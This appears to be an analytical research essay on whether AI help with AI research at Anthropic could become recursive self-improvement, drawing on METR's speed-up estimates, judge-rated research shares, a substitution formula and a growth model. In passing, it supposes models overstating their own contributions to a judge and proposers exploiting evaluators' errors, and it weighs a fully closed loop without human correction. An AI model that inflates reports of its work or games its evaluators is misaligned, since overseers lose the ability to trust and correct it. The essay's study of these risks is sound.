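The first two figures come from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which also reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR's November result revises the September finding, but much of the difference comes from new data. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that one could still argue from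 public models alone that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. The case for a steeper trend therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers this only plausible for the models of mid-July, and agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

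The data can't settle whether the ratio is above or below two, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy also uses a different baseline from METR's. It compares the present with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped, while METR compares it with the average over a particular 19 months. If some earlier sustained period was faster than that average, the policy's ratio is lower than 1.9.

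Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and computing credit from the companies it studies.

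### Anthropic's own ratings

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff were much more optimistic than the index would suggest, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research. The risk report relied on a staff survey that was hard to interpret because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

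Anthropic has also published the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which it defines as taking the lead under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the evaluator is a learned judge that grades work by its own family of models.

Such a judge could easily be wrong by several percentage points. If it recognised 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly counted 10% of the rest, it would report a true share of 20% as 26%. But a constant error rate can't explain the rise. A judge that wrongly counted 10% of the work Claude didn't lead would have reported about 10% in February, when Claude led almost nothing, and this one reported under 1%. For error to explain the rise, the error rate would have had to grow too, perhaps because newer models describe their contributions more confidently.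 Outside experts could test for this by rating a small set of projects in both months.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from the series that Claude will lead research inside Anthropic by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter. Teams probably handed over the work that was easiest to check first, so handing over the rest could well be slower.

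### Faster coding and the work around it

How much a company gains from automating its checkable work depends on how well that work can substitute for the rest. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR (2026) published a calculation by Thomas Kwa of what this implies for individual researchers. He divides research into coding and everything else, which would include choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The key quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code makes up for less of the other work.

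Kwa's figures match a standard economic formula for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding:

U = [½ × g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is how many times faster she now codes, and U is her uplift, or how many times as much research she gets done. The formula assumes that she divides her time between the two kinds of work in the most productive way. It gives these results for the two cases he describes, along with a prediction for much faster coding:

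| | Other work hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | Other work easy to replace (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed-up that yields eight times the code | 23 | 4.2 |
| Share of her time now spent coding | 17% | 95% |
| Uplift today | 2.75 | 3.1 |
| Uplift if coding became 1,000 times faster | 3.8 | About 700 |

The uplift today is nearly the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the eightfold rise in code which one is true. But as coding gets faster, the two cases diverge. In the first, the researcher spends most of her time on work that coding can't replace, and her uplift can never exceed 4. In the second, her uplift keeps rising almost without limit.

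This probably best shows why people can agree that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research and still disagree about what happens next. A record of how Anthropic's researchers now spend their time would help distinguish the two cases. The calculation also uses merged code to measure useful code, but reviewers with eight times as much to read may let more bad code through. Even if the uplift for individuals is correct, the company would not get all of it, because its experiments also need computing power.

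### Whether skill transfers from checkable tasks

The other work would be easier to automate if training on checkable tasks also improved a model's judgement. The most direct recent test of this is METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new measurements included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

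METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring the arguments. In the same week, OpenAI reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

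A model that could design good evaluations could create new scores for an improvement loop, and one that could reliably grade arguments could serve as a judge where no test exists. On this evidence, models can't yet do either well enough to replace people.

But models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those of a year ago "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than usefulness to METR's staff, or the two findings would contradict each other. If most of the year's extra training was in coding and mathematics, the improvement suggests that some of the skill carried over. However, companies also train models directly on open-ended work, for example with the rubric rewards that improved research plans in the study by Goel and colleagues, and the improvement could have come from that training.

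Other experiments on transfer also had mixed results. The meta agents in *Hyperagents* were useful in a new domain, while the alignment agents' gains carried over only when several benchmarks guided the search. The model that did well in the alignment work did badly on open-ended research papers, so a model that performs well with a clear target may still lack good judgement when it doesn't have one.

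Gains in coding could transfer to judgement slowly. If judgement improves at the same rate as coding but a year or two behind, evaluators would delay the loop without limiting how far it goes. If judgement levels off, evaluators would become a lasting limit. Two ratings a year apart can't distinguish these cases, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to grade each attempt, so the data come in slowly, and graders will sometimes disagree.

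### Whether evaluators stop the loop, slow it or hardly matter

People who think evaluators will stop the loop can point to literature surveys, which show strong self-improvement mostly in tasks with exact answers or tests. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a paper with Stroebl on resampling, supplied a mechanism by proving that more attempts can't overcome an evaluator's false positives. Kapoor has also said he isn't surprised that models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration is what one would expect from a company rapidly using up the checkable part of its work.

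The usual reply is that a company doesn't need an automated evaluator for everything. People can keep judging the hard parts while AI does the rest, and at Anthropic that has apparently been enough to double the pace. The surveys also mostly cover small published systems, and a company with a large budget can pay for scores that academics can't afford.

Nathan Lambert's essay *Lossy self-improvement* takes the middle position, that AI speeds up AI research but each round of improvement loses some of the gain to friction. The outlet Transformer has made a related case about data. The cycle-time calculation illustrates this view. If people's judgements and slow experiments took up 30% of the original research cycle and AI can't speed them up, the whole cycle can't run more than about 3.3 times as fast. A company could then double its pace fairly easily but couldn't double it again.

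The doubling limits how large that fixed part can be, because a company whose cycles run twice as fast can't have spent more than half of each original cycle on work that AI left untouched. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest views of computing power as a bottleneck. It doesn't rule out the view that computing power starts to limit progress a little later, which he always found more plausible. AI may also speed up the judging and the experiments, which would shrink the fixed part as models improve.

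On the third view, evaluators won't matter much any time soon, because AI research already has the scores it needs. In the past, lower training loss has come with broad gains in ability, including in skills that nobody scored during training. If that continues, a self-improvement loop could lower the loss, speed up the code and leave the harder judgements to the better model that results. Where a score is missing, companies can pay experts to write tasks and ways to grade them, as they already do. METR did not find a significant bottleneck for the next year, which fits this view. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

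The weakest step here is the link between lower loss and greater ability. It has held for models that people designed, but a loop that tried thousands of changes to lower the loss might find some that improve only prediction. Paying experts to build evaluations has limits too, since SWE-bench Verified still had serious flaws after thousands of expert reviews. Expert-written tasks can measure performance on a well-understood job, but they help much less with a question that experts haven't yet learned to answer.

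The middle of the three views seems to fit the present evidence best, since the pace has risen while people still make the most important decisions. It's less clear that this view will still fit if companies try to remove people from those decisions.

### Choosing the question before scoring the answers

One objection applies even to perfect evaluators. An evaluator scores answers to a question someone has already chosen, so its scores can't show whether a company should be working on something else. For that reason, Chen and colleagues treat the choice of question as a separate bottleneck in their survey.

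Suppose a search loop had been told a few years ago to improve ordinary language models, with accurate benchmarks and plenty of computing power. It could have made steady progress along the slower of the two trends that Epoch found, and its development scores would have shown no problem. To reach the faster trend, someone had to decide that training models to reason was worth trying before it had a record of success.

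A company could also search over research directions by starting many projects and moving resources to those that produce the largest gains. This search would be slow, and its scores would be noisy. With 20 month-long projects running at a time, the company would try 240 directions in a year, whereas the alignment agents scored about 150 methods in two days. A month may also be too short for a good direction to produce gains. After weak results in badly designed tests, the agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned ideas that experts found promising.

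Even a loop with the right question may not think of the right answer, as Epoch's test of AI agents showed.

The objection is weaker while people choose the directions. They make these choices far less often than routine technical ones, so even slow decisions needn't delay the work for long. The objection is much stronger against a fully closed loop, in which AI would have to choose the questions itself and bad choices would be hard to correct. METR found that AI has not yet made the most important contributions to training on its own, so nobody has seen how well it would choose in such a loop.

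### Evaluator quality in a growth model

Economists have begun to model whether AI's help with AI research could sustain its own acceleration. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper on this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR research note. Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages that show where each assumption enters. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI.

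A common growth equation for research captures these stages, and evaluator quality can enter it as one extra factor, q, which the usual equation leaves out:

growth rate of A = q × E^λ / A^β

A is the capability of AI and E is total research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The new factor q is the share of apparent improvements that turn out to be real. If effort grows with capability as A^γ, which covers Davidson's first two stages, then

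growth rate of A = q × A^(λγ − β)

The middle position can be expressed mathematically. With a constant q, progress accelerates if λγ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller, regardless of evaluator quality. An evaluator that loses half of the value makes everything take twice as long, but an accelerating loop still accelerates.

If q instead falls in proportion to A^(−δ) as the models improve, perhaps because better proposers exploit more of the evaluators' errors, progress accelerates only if λγ is greater than β + δ. Evaluators that get worse fast enough can therefore turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one.

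Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of capability adds enough research effort to multiply the growth rate by 1.5, while harder problems multiply it by 0.8. The net effect is a factor of 1.2, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 10 and 8.3 months. An evaluator that always loses half the gains doubles these times to 24, 20 and 16.7 months. If the evaluator instead starts out perfect and loses a quarter of its quality at each doubling, the factor falls to 0.9, and the doublings take 12, 13.3 and 14.8 months.

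The first and third cases look almost the same early on, so one year of fast progress is little help in telling which is true. The experiments with learned judges don't settle it either, since the error grew for some judges and stayed level for others. If models keep getting better at designing evaluations, as METR's ratings suggest, q could rise with capability, and evaluators would then speed up the loop.

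Davidson's second stage can also include evaluators. If people have to approve every important result, their time is a separate input to E, and extra AI labour adds little once they are fully occupied. Kwa's calculation with σ = 0.5 describes such a loop. In the growth equation, γ would then shrink as AI improved, and the acceleration would eventually stop even if the people approving results never made a mistake.

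An AI company could estimate how q changes by recording, for each generation of models, the gain predicted from small experiments and the gain measured at full size. If the measured gain fell further behind the predicted gain with each generation, evaluators would be starting to limit improvement, even if benchmark scores were still rising.
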